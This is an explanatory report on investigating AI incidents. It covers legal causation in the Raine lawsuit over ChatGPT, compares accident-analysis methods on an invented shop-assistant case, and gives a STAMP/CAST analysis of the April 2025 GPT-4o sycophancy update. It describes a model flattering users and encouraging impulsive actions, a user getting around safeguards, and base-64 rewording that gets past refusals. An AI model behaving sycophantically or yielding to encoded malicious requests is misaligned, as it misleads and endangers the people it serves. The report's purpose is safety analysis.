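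It may be impossible to know what would have happened in an individual case without the chatbot. WKBW also quotes a bereaved mother, Reiley, who said "we won't and can't know" whether her daughter Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she had not confided in ChatGPT.

### Legal causation and the safety question

The Raines' claims, which a court has yet to decide, include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

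The but-for test would require the Raines to show that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves. But conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so OpenAI's evidence about earlier risk and other sources of information is important.

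Foreseeability concerns what a company could reasonably have expected. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a related suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues in that suit that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is harder to make about Adam if the company's system flagged 377 of his messages. The parties could still dispute whether an automated flag that no employee read counts as knowledge.

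OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT also depends on what the company could foresee. Its rules prohibited what he was doing, but it had trained its models to handle such conversations since early 2023, so it expected them. His alleged attempts to get around the safeguards support the defence better, though companies know that users, especially teenagers, try this. If a jury finds both sides at fault, California law can reduce the damages in proportion to Adam's share of the fault.

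Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. A state can probably show that a safety claim was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so a win for the states would not decide the Raines' case.

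A safety investigator looks for changes that would have made the harm less likely, and does not need to prove that any of them would have saved Adam. For example, OpenAI could have had a person review any account that sent several high-scoring messages in a week. Adam sent 23 messages that scored above 90%, so this rule could plausibly have identified him in time, depending on when he sent them.

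The investigator also has to consider how the change would affect everyone else. OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week. Some users might also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew a stranger could read their messages, and they might not turn to a person instead. A rule that responds to a rising pattern over weeks, starting with known minors, would need fewer reviewers and intrude on fewer people. These considerations largely determine whether the safeguard is a good idea, though they matter little to whether OpenAI is liable for one death.

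### Whether naming the user's behaviour blames the victim

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of trying to "find fault in everyone else" and of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work. Many people would react the same way to any report that lists a dead teenager's behaviour among the causes. The family has to read such a list, and a company can use it to divert attention from its own decisions.

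An investigation is more useful if it includes the user's circumstances. A safer product could detect and respond to Adam's age, his long late-night sessions and his growing isolation. Listing these as contributing factors does not imply that he was at fault, and a 16-year-old in crisis is the party least able to change the conditions around him.

The wording of a finding affects whether it focuses on the user or the product. "He failed to heed more than 100 warnings" is a judgement about Adam. "ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, and the referrals did not lead to effective help" describes the same events but raises a question for OpenAI about why the product kept repeating a response that was not working. The record should also allow for the possibility that some of those referrals helped for a while.

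When a user tries to get around a safeguard, an investigator should record what the user wrote, how ChatGPT responded and whether earlier messages had already made the risk clear. If a user in obvious danger can remove a safeguard by giving a different reason for the request, the investigator should record the safeguard's reliance on the stated reason as a factor that the developer controls.

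## Choosing an accident-analysis method

Investigators may identify a dozen contributing factors and still lack a clear account of how those factors are connected. Safety researchers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have developed methods for working this out, most of them long before language models existed. The methods differ in where the analysis starts and how far it extends beyond the immediate failure, so the choice of method partly determines which causes investigators find.

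An invented incident can show how the methods differ. An online power-tool shop answers customers with an assistant built on another company's model. On 12 May the shop publishes a new returns page that tells customers not to post damaged batteries, but one of the ten servers that run the assistant keeps the old page. On 3 June the shop begins a trial of a shorter system prompt. The previous prompt told the assistant to ask what was wrong with a product, but the new one tells it to settle refund requests in the first reply.

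On 19 June a customer writes, "The battery on my drill has gone. How do I get a refund?" She means the battery has swollen. The assistant receives the old page, answers as though the battery were flat, and sends her a prepaid label for posting it back. The parcel catches fire in a courier's van and burns the driver's hands.

### Five whys

The simplest method is to ask why the incident happened, then ask why about the answer, and so on, usually about five times. Augment Code, a software company, credits the technique to the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda and says that Toyota's production system made it popular. At the shop, the answers could be:

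1. The parcel caught fire because the customer had posted a damaged battery.
2. She posted it because the assistant told her to.
3. The assistant told her to because it had not asked what was wrong with the battery.
4. It had not asked because the new prompt told it to settle refunds in the first reply.
5. The shop had changed the prompt because managers wanted shorter conversations.

This method takes about an hour and gets people past the first explanation, but it follows a single chain of causes. A colleague could instead answer the third question by saying that the assistant had received an old returns page, which would lead to the faulty server. Both chains are accurate, but the repair suggested by either one would leave the other fault in place. The person asking the questions also decides where to stop.

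Blumen's *How, Not Why* recommends asking how a software outage happened rather than why. People tend to answer "why" with one reason and "how" with a description, which is more likely to include several conditions. An investigator who prefers to keep the five whys can ask at each step what else had to be true, which produces a tree of causes instead of a chain.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The analyst stops at basic events, whose frequency someone can measure or estimate.

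At the shop, the top event is that a customer with a damaged battery gets an instruction to post it. Three things have to happen together (an AND gate): the assistant receives the old page, the customer's message doesn't mention the damage, and the assistant doesn't ask. The old page can arrive in two ways (an OR gate), either through the faulty server or because the search ranks an archived copy above the new page. Suppose the logs give these rates for refund requests about damaged batteries:

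| Basic event | Rate |
|---|---|
| The faulty server handles the request | 10% |
| The search ranks an archived copy first | 5% |
| The message does not mention the damage | 40% |
| The assistant does not ask, because the request is in the trial | 20% |

If these events are independent, the chance that the old page arrives is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. The chance of the top event is 0.145 × 0.40 × 0.20, which is 1.16%, or about 12 requests in 1,000.

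But suppose the shop ran the trial on two of its ten servers, and one of those two was the faulty server. Every rate in the table is still correct. Half of the trial requests now go through the faulty server, so 1 − (0.50 × 0.95), or 52.5%, of trial requests get the old page. The chance of the top event becomes 0.20 × 0.525 × 0.40, or 4.2%. Multiplying the separate rates understated the risk by a factor of about 3.6. Analysts can avoid this error by counting how often the events occur together in the logs, or by adding the shared cause to the tree as its own event.

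A fault tree also helps investigators choose repairs. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, but only if all of them occur, like one of Rothman's sufficient causes. This tree has two minimal cut sets, and both include the missing question. Restoring the question would therefore block both, while repairing the server would still let the archived copy through.

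A fault tree's OR gate is useful when investigators can't tell from the evidence which of two things happened. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on accident analysis, discusses a 1999 fire on the cargo ship Nanticoke, in which leaking fuel met a hot surface on a generator, either an exposed tap or an exhaust manifold. A fault tree can include both surfaces until tests rule one out. The chapter also describes a type of chart that places each actor's actions on a timeline. This type has no OR gate, so the chart of this fire could show only the generator as a whole.

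Fault trees are more complicated for language models because the model will sometimes give a safe answer even when all the conditions are present. The analyst therefore needs to add an event for the model's response, and can estimate its rate from replays. If the model gives the bad instruction in 70% of replays, the 4.2% falls to about 2.9%. A tree also leaves out whatever the analyst didn't think of, and it has no obvious place for a condition such as pressure to shorten conversations.

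Language models can help draft fault trees. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, used models to infer possible causes from incident reports, and Sidhu and colleagues cite the work as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis for AI incidents. It was a four-week course project that showed the approach is possible but did not establish that the inferred causes were right. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, had a model rate the severity of harm in the AI Incident Database. In spot checks, the model's rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Newer models may do better, but inferring a cause from a news report is probably harder than rating the harm, because the report may not include the cause.

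*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) recommends that a person build the tree while a model suggests further causes. It is sensible for the analyst to list causes alone first, because a neat draft from the model can distract from missing causes.

### Swiss cheese and HFACS

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are mistakes by people close to the event. Others are dormant conditions, such as a missing procedure, which may have existed for years.

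The shop's slices include the current returns page, the question about the fault, the warning label on the battery and the courier's check on what a parcel contains. Listing them shows that the label and the courier's check failed too, which neither the five whys nor the fault tree identified. The picture is also easy to explain to managers. But it doesn't show why the holes opened or whether they are connected, and it encourages people to add more slices. If the shop has a second AI model check each answer against the same outdated page, that model will miss the errors that come from the page.

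The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's idea into categories for aviation accidents. Ezell and colleagues list its four levels with an example of each, and the last column applies them to the shop.

| Level | Example from Ezell and colleagues | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors | An engineer overlooks the server that kept the old page |
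| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Environmental factors | No alert appears when an update fails |
| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | A manager approves the trial without a test on damaged goods |
| Organisational influences | Organisational processes | Targets reward short conversations |

Fixed categories make it easier to compare many incidents. Al-Wardi used HFACS to analyse 40 Royal Air Force of Oman accidents from 1980 to 2002 and found it workable.

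However, the categories describe people. An investigator must either file the assistant's answer under unsafe acts, which treats a language model like a pilot, or leave the model out of the analysis. HFACS also follows the chain of command within one organisation, so it largely omits the courier and the model's developer.

### AcciMap

Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap is a one-page diagram of how several organisations contributed to an accident. The analyst lists the organisations, people and equipment involved by level, from the government at the top to the scene of the accident at the bottom, and places each contributing factor at the right level. The analyst then draws arrows from each factor to the ones it influenced.

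The shop's map would have transport rules for damaged batteries at the top, then the shop, the courier and the developer, then managers and staff, with the conversation and the battery at the bottom. Drawing it could reveal gaps in communication between organisations and teams. For example, the shop's safety staff may have told the web team about the new policy but not the people who run the assistant. The courier may have had no way to warn the shop that customers were posting damaged batteries.

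The diagram's weakness is its arrows. One arrow may mean "caused", another "allowed" and a third "made more likely", and the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect was. It also doesn't show the evidence for each arrow, so the one from the targets to the new prompt could be based on an email or on a guess. Labelling each arrow with its evidence, as in an incident record, would help.

The map also has no natural upper limit. Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, discuss a British Airways flight that lost a cockpit window in 1990. The official report did not trace causes as high as central government, but a later analysis included airline privatisation and looser oversight. Both may be accurate, but an airline can't act on a finding about economic policy. The choice of where to stop depends on who will read the report and what they can change.

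Fowler and colleagues also had ChatGPT 3.5 draft analyses of the accident. It wrote a credible description of the actors and their connections, but its AcciMap diagrams were superficial even after corrections. That model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The task was also unusually easy, because the official findings were already public.

### FRAM and normal accident theory

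Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) begins with ordinary work, whereas most methods begin with what went wrong. The analyst lists the activities a system needs, called functions, and describes what each one depends on and how much it varies from day to day. An accident can happen when ordinary variations coincide and reinforce one another, even if no single part has failed.

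Interviews at the shop might show that new pages had often reached some servers weeks late. Nobody noticed, because the assistant used to ask what was wrong and refer cases of damaged batteries to staff. The people who removed that question didn't know it had been making up for the late updates. An investigator who looked only for failures could easily miss this, because the question had never failed.

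FRAM suits language models in one respect, because their responses vary even when nothing is broken. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) notes that a plausible but wrong output can pass through review and publication even though each step works as intended. But a FRAM analysis requires long interviews about normal work, and it doesn't rank the variations it finds or give their probabilities. It can also make a plain fault that needs fixing, such as the shop server's failure to update, look like normal variation.

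Charles Perrow's normal accident theory explains why failures with several causes arise, but it does not provide a procedure for investigating them. Perrow argued that accidents are a normal property of systems that have both high interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another with little slack. In these systems, small failures will sometimes combine to cause an accident.

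Popchanovska and colleagues see both features in AI systems built into a company's workflow, where automated steps can quickly turn an output into a decision that is hard to reverse. The shop's assistant sent a postage label in the same reply as the instruction. If a staff member had needed to approve labels for batteries, there would have been time to catch the mistake.

The theory is hard to test, because almost any system can look complex after an accident. It is still a good reason to add slack where a mistake would do serious harm.

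Nancy Leveson's STAMP treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, so analysts look for controls that were missing, inadequate or based on poor feedback. CAST is the STAMP procedure for investigating accidents.

### Two schemes for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues' three categories for agent incidents, introduced earlier, draw on human-factors methods. The table lists the kinds of factor in each category and applies them to the shop.

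| Category | Kinds of factor | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The new prompt discourages a necessary question; the software supplies an old page |
| Contextual factors | Task definition, tools, information | The page is out of date; "gone" could mean flat or swollen |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | The assistant treats "gone" as "flat" on too little information, and answers without considering a question |

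Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the system and the context. The categories overlap, as the old page shows, and are mainly useful for generating explanations that investigators can test.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only for flaws that people can observe in an agent's output or behaviour. The term doesn't imply human-like thought, and they don't assume that an agent really goes through the four steps in order. "The assistant misunderstood the customer" therefore describes the answer without explaining it. To find out whether the ambiguity mattered, investigators could change "gone" to "swollen" and replay the conversation. If the assistant still tells the customer to post the battery, they would do better to examine the old page or the model's training.

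The labels can also reveal similarities between incidents. Some models have complied with malicious requests they would normally refuse when someone rewrote them in base-64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. Some have failed tasks in other languages that they could do in English. Ezell and colleagues group both as failures of understanding, in which changing the form of a request affects the response even though the meaning stays the same. A company that has seen one of these problems has a reason to test for the other.

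They acknowledge that their list will miss factors specific to particular industries. The list also has no category for management, so the shop's targets and approval of the trial would not appear. An investigator can add the top two levels of HFACS to cover management.

A more recent scheme is based on failures that nobody noticed at first. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed 22 of them in a personal-assistant system between April and June 2026. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, and its automated checks had passed while it was failing. For each incident, Wu identified:

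- the trigger, which started the failure;
- the amplifier, a flaw in the design that let it spread;
- the concealer, which kept people from noticing;
- the reason the conditions had not coincided before.

In one incident, a malformed character in collected text made a request fail. The software stored the error messages as research notes for a language model. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The malformed character triggered the failure, and mixing error messages with data amplified it. The failure stayed hidden because the digest was fluent and looked like any other. Sending error messages to a separate channel was enough to interrupt this sequence.

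Wu calls a repair that addresses only the trigger "cosmetic", since another trigger will occur. In the shop's incident, the trigger was the customer's vague message, and the amplifiers were the new prompt and the old page. The concealer was the dashboard, which recorded the conversation as resolved in one reply, which was how the trial measured success. The other methods could have included the dashboard, but an investigator could complete most of them without considering it.

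Asking why the conditions had not coincided before helps to explain the timing. Customers had always written vague messages, and the old page had been wrong since 12 May, but the question protected them until the prompt changed on 3 June. Being the last change doesn't make the prompt change the main cause.

The failures Wu reports stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of them. In a review of 15 incidents, the existing checks would not have fully prevented any, but checks added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence of 13.

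These figures come from one system over eight weeks, and they exclude failures that tests caught in time and any still undetected. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped run the system, wrote the incident reports and classified the causes without independent reviewers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to other systems. The four questions are still worth using because they take little time and one of them is about detection.

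### How far analysts agree

If two competent people apply the same method to the same accident, they should reach similar results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a controlled test in which thirty safety practitioners and researchers analysed the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber automated car in Arizona in 2018. After training, they spent an hour on each of AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that links factors to a network of tasks. They repeated all three analyses four weeks later.

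The table gives agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 means no relationship and 0.8 counts as strong. The comparison between analysts covers ten of the more experienced participants.

| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different analysts (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| With the same analyst's earlier work (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

None of the methods reached an acceptable level of agreement. Agreement was especially poor on AcciMap's arrows. Analysts typically matched 57% of one another's choices about a factor's level but only 27% of one another's arrows. When they repeated their own analysis, they matched only 36% of their earlier arrows on average. A single AcciMap is therefore weak evidence that one factor influenced another.

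Analysts agreed with each other more when they used STAMP-CAST, but its task may have been easier. Participants received a completed diagram of the system and 17 factors to place on it. For AcciMap, they received 37 factors and had to draw the arrows themselves. In a real investigation, analysts also have to find the factors, so they would probably agree with each other less, whichever method they used.

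Published analyses of real accidents show a similar pattern. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) compared four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, two using STAMP and two using AcciMap. The contributing factors overlapped by 61% between the STAMP analyses and by 31% between the AcciMap analyses. A later version of the comparison put these figures at 65% and 38%, and found only 8% overlap between the two methods. With two analyses per method, the difference could reflect the analysts more than the methods. Filho and colleagues found that the recommendations reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge.

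In a health care study, three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed more about factors close to the event than about organisational ones, which is a problem for anyone who chooses the method mainly to find organisational causes.

None of these comparisons included HFACS or FRAM, and they provide little evidence about how much effort the methods take. The one hour per analysis didn't include gathering evidence, so an investigation would need far more time. Agreement also doesn't show that an analysis is correct, since several people can make the same mistake. An earlier test of the same three methods compared trained practitioners with experts and again found only weak to moderate agreement.

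Merging several analyses only partly helps, because the result includes everyone's false factors along with the true ones. It is better for two people to analyze the incident separately, compare their results and recheck the evidence where they differ. For language models, replaying the incident can settle some of those disagreements.

### Hindsight and responsibility

People who know how an incident ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The shop's new prompt looks reckless after the fire, but on 3 June the manager may have seen only a test in which conversations got shorter and complaints did not rise. According to Fowler and colleagues, one step in CAST is to explain why people thought they were doing the right thing at the time. Investigators can do this with any method if they consider only what each person could see on the day.

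They can also measure the bias. The shop could show ten reviewers all 12 prompt changes from that spring, without mentioning the fire, and ask which ones need a safety test. If only one reviewer picks the refund change, it would be unfair to conclude that the manager should have known. Routinely testing every change would also be a better remedy than relying on managers' judgement.

Investigators have expectations of their own. Before Verizon had explained a large outage, Hochstein predicted in *Telling the wrong story* that planned maintenance would turn out to be a factor. An investigator can likewise list the causes they expect before opening the logs. If the final report contains only those causes, someone should check whether the team looked for others.

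Critics often object that the broader methods dilute responsibility. If the targets, the server, the courier and the customer's wording all contributed, the company can say that nobody was at fault. This concern is reasonable, particularly when a report blames "culture" or "complexity". Popchanovska and colleagues cite research on the "responsibility gap" around AI failures and argue that corporate denial can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and the public need.

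However, a narrow method can hide responsibility too. A chain of whys that ends with the customer's vague message or a junior engineer's oversight leaves out the manager who approved the trial. A good AcciMap includes that manager, along with the courier and the developer. Factors with no owner dilute responsibility. Nobody can tell what to do from "Communication was poor." "The safety team did not tell the team that runs the assistant about the new policy" identifies who could have acted, so a court or employer can decide whether they had a duty to. The shop can't use normal accident theory as an excuse either, because it chose to send labels automatically.

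### Matching the method to the incident

The more elaborate methods are seldom worth the time for a minor incident. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* sorts methods by how tightly coupled a system is and how easily people can describe and predict it. Nuclear power as a whole is tightly coupled and hard to predict, which favours FRAM and STAMP. But most incidents the industry investigates are simpler, and simpler methods suit them.

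A deployed language model is rarely tractable, but its coupling varies by product. An assistant that drafts replies for staff to check is loosely coupled, while one that sends payments or postage labels is tightly coupled. Incidents involving the same model may therefore need different analysis methods in different products.

The methods also work well together. The shop's incident injured someone and involved several companies, so an AcciMap is justified. The shop could start with Ezell and colleagues' categories to decide what to replay, and use a fault tree to compare repairs. The times in the table are rough estimates for the analysis and don't include gathering the evidence.

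| Method | Severity | Evidence available | Organisations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys, with "what else?" at each step | Minor harm or a simple near miss | A transcript and people who know the system | One | 1–2 hours |
| Trigger, amplifier and concealer | Any, if the failure went unnoticed | A timeline and monitoring records | One or two | Half a day |
| Ezell and colleagues' categories | Any incident involving an agent | Prompts, logs and tool records | One or two | 1–2 days |
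| Fault tree | Moderate or severe, when repairs compete | Failure rates from logs or replays | One or two | 2–5 days |
| HFACS | Any, when comparing many incidents | Interviews and records of supervision | One | 1–3 days per incident |
| AcciMap | Severe | Documents and interviews from each organisation | Three or more | 1–3 weeks |
| FRAM | Severe, when no part clearly failed | Interviews and observation of normal work | One to three | 2–6 weeks |
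| STAMP and CAST | Severe, when controls or oversight failed | Records of decisions, controls and feedback | Two or more | 2–6 weeks |

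## A systems analysis of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. Nothing appears to have broken. The training worked, the tests gave good results, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Leveson's STAMP suits a case like this because analysts using it look for missing or weak control, whether or not a part broke.

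### Safety as a control problem

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) starts from safety constraints, which are limits that a system's behaviour must stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Controllers, which can be people, teams, regulators or software, enforce these limits. A controller acts on the process below it, receives feedback about the result, and uses its "process model", its picture of the process's current state, to decide what to do next. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong, usually after feedback was incorrect, missing or late.

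Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* describes four ways a controller can go wrong. The controller can take an action that creates a hazard, fail to take a necessary action, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon.

In 2014, a reactor exploded at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that the plant's safety devices worked as designed. One of them shut the gas discharge system to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, because they thought it was starting too slowly and had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed the catalyst could not react with the liquid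 used to warm it. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

CAST, the investigation method based on STAMP, has five steps. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook, gives them roughly as follows:

1. Assemble the basic facts, including the loss, the hazard, the constraint and the events, without assigning blame.
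2. Model the control structure that existed for this hazard.
3. Examine why each component of the structure did not prevent the loss.
4. Identify flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or changes over time.
5. Recommend changes, assign responsibility for them and check whether they work.

Investigators also write down questions as they go, which is useful to outsiders. Leveson analysed the Moerdijk explosion from the official report and, where it lacked information, inserted questions its investigators could have asked.

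An outsider has less evidence in the GPT-4o case because nearly everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. The main source, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and calls its explanation of the training an "early assessment". An incident record would label its statements about training, testing and the launch "company's account". It would label conclusions drawn from those statements "inferred", and they can be no more reliable than the statements themselves.

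### The loss and the violated constraint

The first step of CAST begins with the events.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Over the next two days | OpenAI monitors early use and user feedback |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version |
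| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete |

The new version therefore ran for two to three days after full release before OpenAI acted to restrain it, and for about four days before it was fully removed. Because the prompt had changed by Monday, user reports from that day concern a different system from the one people used over the weekend.

OpenAI writes that the update flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither that post nor the company's later one reports how many of them used the updated model or whether any came to harm. OpenAI raises mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but does not report finding harm in these areas. The loss can be described as insincere and sometimes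 unsafe encouragement from a product that users consulted for advice, with unknown consequences.

The hazard is the state that makes such a loss possible. In this case, the hazard is that ChatGPT agrees with or encourages users whether or not they are right or their plans are safe. An analyst can get a constraint by turning the hazard into a prohibition, as Mylius (2025) does in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The constraint here is that ChatGPT must not agree with or encourage users without regard to the truth or their safety.

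OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A second rule applies to the company, which must not release a version before checking it for sycophancy, but OpenAI had no such check.

### The control structure

The table shows the parts that shaped the update or could have stopped it. OpenAI describes its process but not which teams did what, so the division into parts is inferred.

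| Part | What it acts on | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Training teams | The model, through training data and the choice and weight of reward signals | Tests of each change, then of the combined model |
| Reward signals | The model's habits, by making higher-rated responses more likely | Sampled responses and, for the new signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Offline evaluations | The launch decision, through scores | The model's responses to fixed sets of test questions |
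| Safety evaluations | The launch, which they can block | Responses to tests that mostly concern malicious users |
| Expert testers | The launch decision, through their opinions | Their own conversations with the model |
| A/B tests | The launch decision, through comparisons of the old and new versions | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users |
| Launch decision-makers | Release, changes to the system prompt, rollback | All of the test results; after release, usage and user feedback |
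| Users | Later training and tests, through their ratings | ChatGPT's responses |

OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users both as the basis of the added reward signal and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. The A/B tests therefore could not serve as an independent check on the new signal (inferred). If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, the signal makes such answers more common, and the tests then record the change as an improvement. The tests' other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage, probably share the problem because they also reflect what people like.

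### Why the controls let the update through

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on CAST, the analyst identifies each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context that explains those actions and the flaws in its process model.

The training teams combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. Adding user ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

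An invented example shows how testing changes separately can miss a problem that they cause together. Suppose the primary reward signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each reduce that lead by 2 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 1 point. With both, the flattering answer leads by 1, and reinforcement learning makes flattering answers more common. The effects on the score add up, but behaviour shifts towards flattery only when both changes are present. A team testing each change separately would see the lead shrink from 3 points to 1, but would get no warning if it recorded only which answer won. OpenAI has not published its reward signals or their weights, so outsiders cannot tell how closely this example matches what happened.

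It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of user ratings was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, was surprised that the company seemed to be using these ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement describes such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Both can be true if the update gave existing data a new role or more weight. To find out, investigators would need to know how much weight the ratings had before and after the update.

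Memory may have contributed in two ways. The update changed how OpenAI trained the model to use memory, and ChatGPT's stored notes about a user also enter the context of each conversation. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. The rollback would have undone the change in training but probably not the effect of the stored notes (inferred). Running the same conversations on both versions, with memory on and off, would separate the two effects.

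OpenAI evaluated the changes together, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy, the behaviour that the combination had produced. A necessary control was therefore not applied. OpenAI had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI treats these scores as a stand-in for how useful a model is, so the people who read them had little reason to worry.

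The safety evaluations could have blocked the launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, and an overly agreeable model endangers people who mean no harm. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress over time.

The small number of users in the A/B test appeared to like the new version. But suppose 95% of conversations are routine and 5% are about serious personal decisions. If 55% of users prefer the new version in the routine conversations and only 20% prefer it in the others, it still wins overall, with about 53%. The missing feedback was a breakdown by subject and a measure of whether the advice was good. OpenAI accepts that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

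Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The testers may have noticed the problem without recognising it as sycophancy (inferred). They had no sycophancy scores to compare with their impressions, and apparently no power to hold the launch (inferred).

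OpenAI's decision-makers then had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against the testers' vague unease. They expected the update to be fairly subtle and launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call". Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the metrics over the testers.

Hindsight may have influenced that judgement. The CAST summary treats the words "should have" as a clue to hindsight bias, and OpenAI writes that it "should've paid closer attention" to the testers' impressions. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator needs to know how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. Suppose they had called four of the last ten versions slightly off, and three of those four caused no trouble. Their unease would then have been right one time in four, which is a weak reason to cancel a launch but enough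 to justify spending a few days finding out what they had noticed. OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding the update, and does not mention a short delay to collect examples.

Users had the least information. They could judge whether an answer pleased them but often could not tell whether it was sound. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so someone whose business plan suddenly received high praise had no particular reason to suspect the model. Even so, user feedback helped make the problem clear to OpenAI by Sunday.

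### Flaws in the structure as a whole

Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest is the events themselves, and the middle is the conditions that produced them, such as a missing evaluation. The highest is weaknesses in how an organisation controls risk, which can lead to many different accidents.

One such weakness was that scores carried more weight than judgement. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from industrial disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. They argue that an organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, not just permit people to object. OpenAI seems to have had such an agreement for some safety results but not for testers' impressions (inferred).

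Another weakness was that OpenAI treated personality separately from safety. The company admits that it reviewed general model behaviour less formally than the safety risks it tracked. Because flattery counted as a matter of style, a problem that could affect mental health received the less formal review.

OpenAI says that people had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. The untested catalyst at Moerdijk is a close parallel, because in both cases the controls relied on an assumption that was no longer true. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change and recommends monitoring the assumptions behind a design. One suitable indicator would be the share of ChatGPT conversations in which people ask for personal advice.

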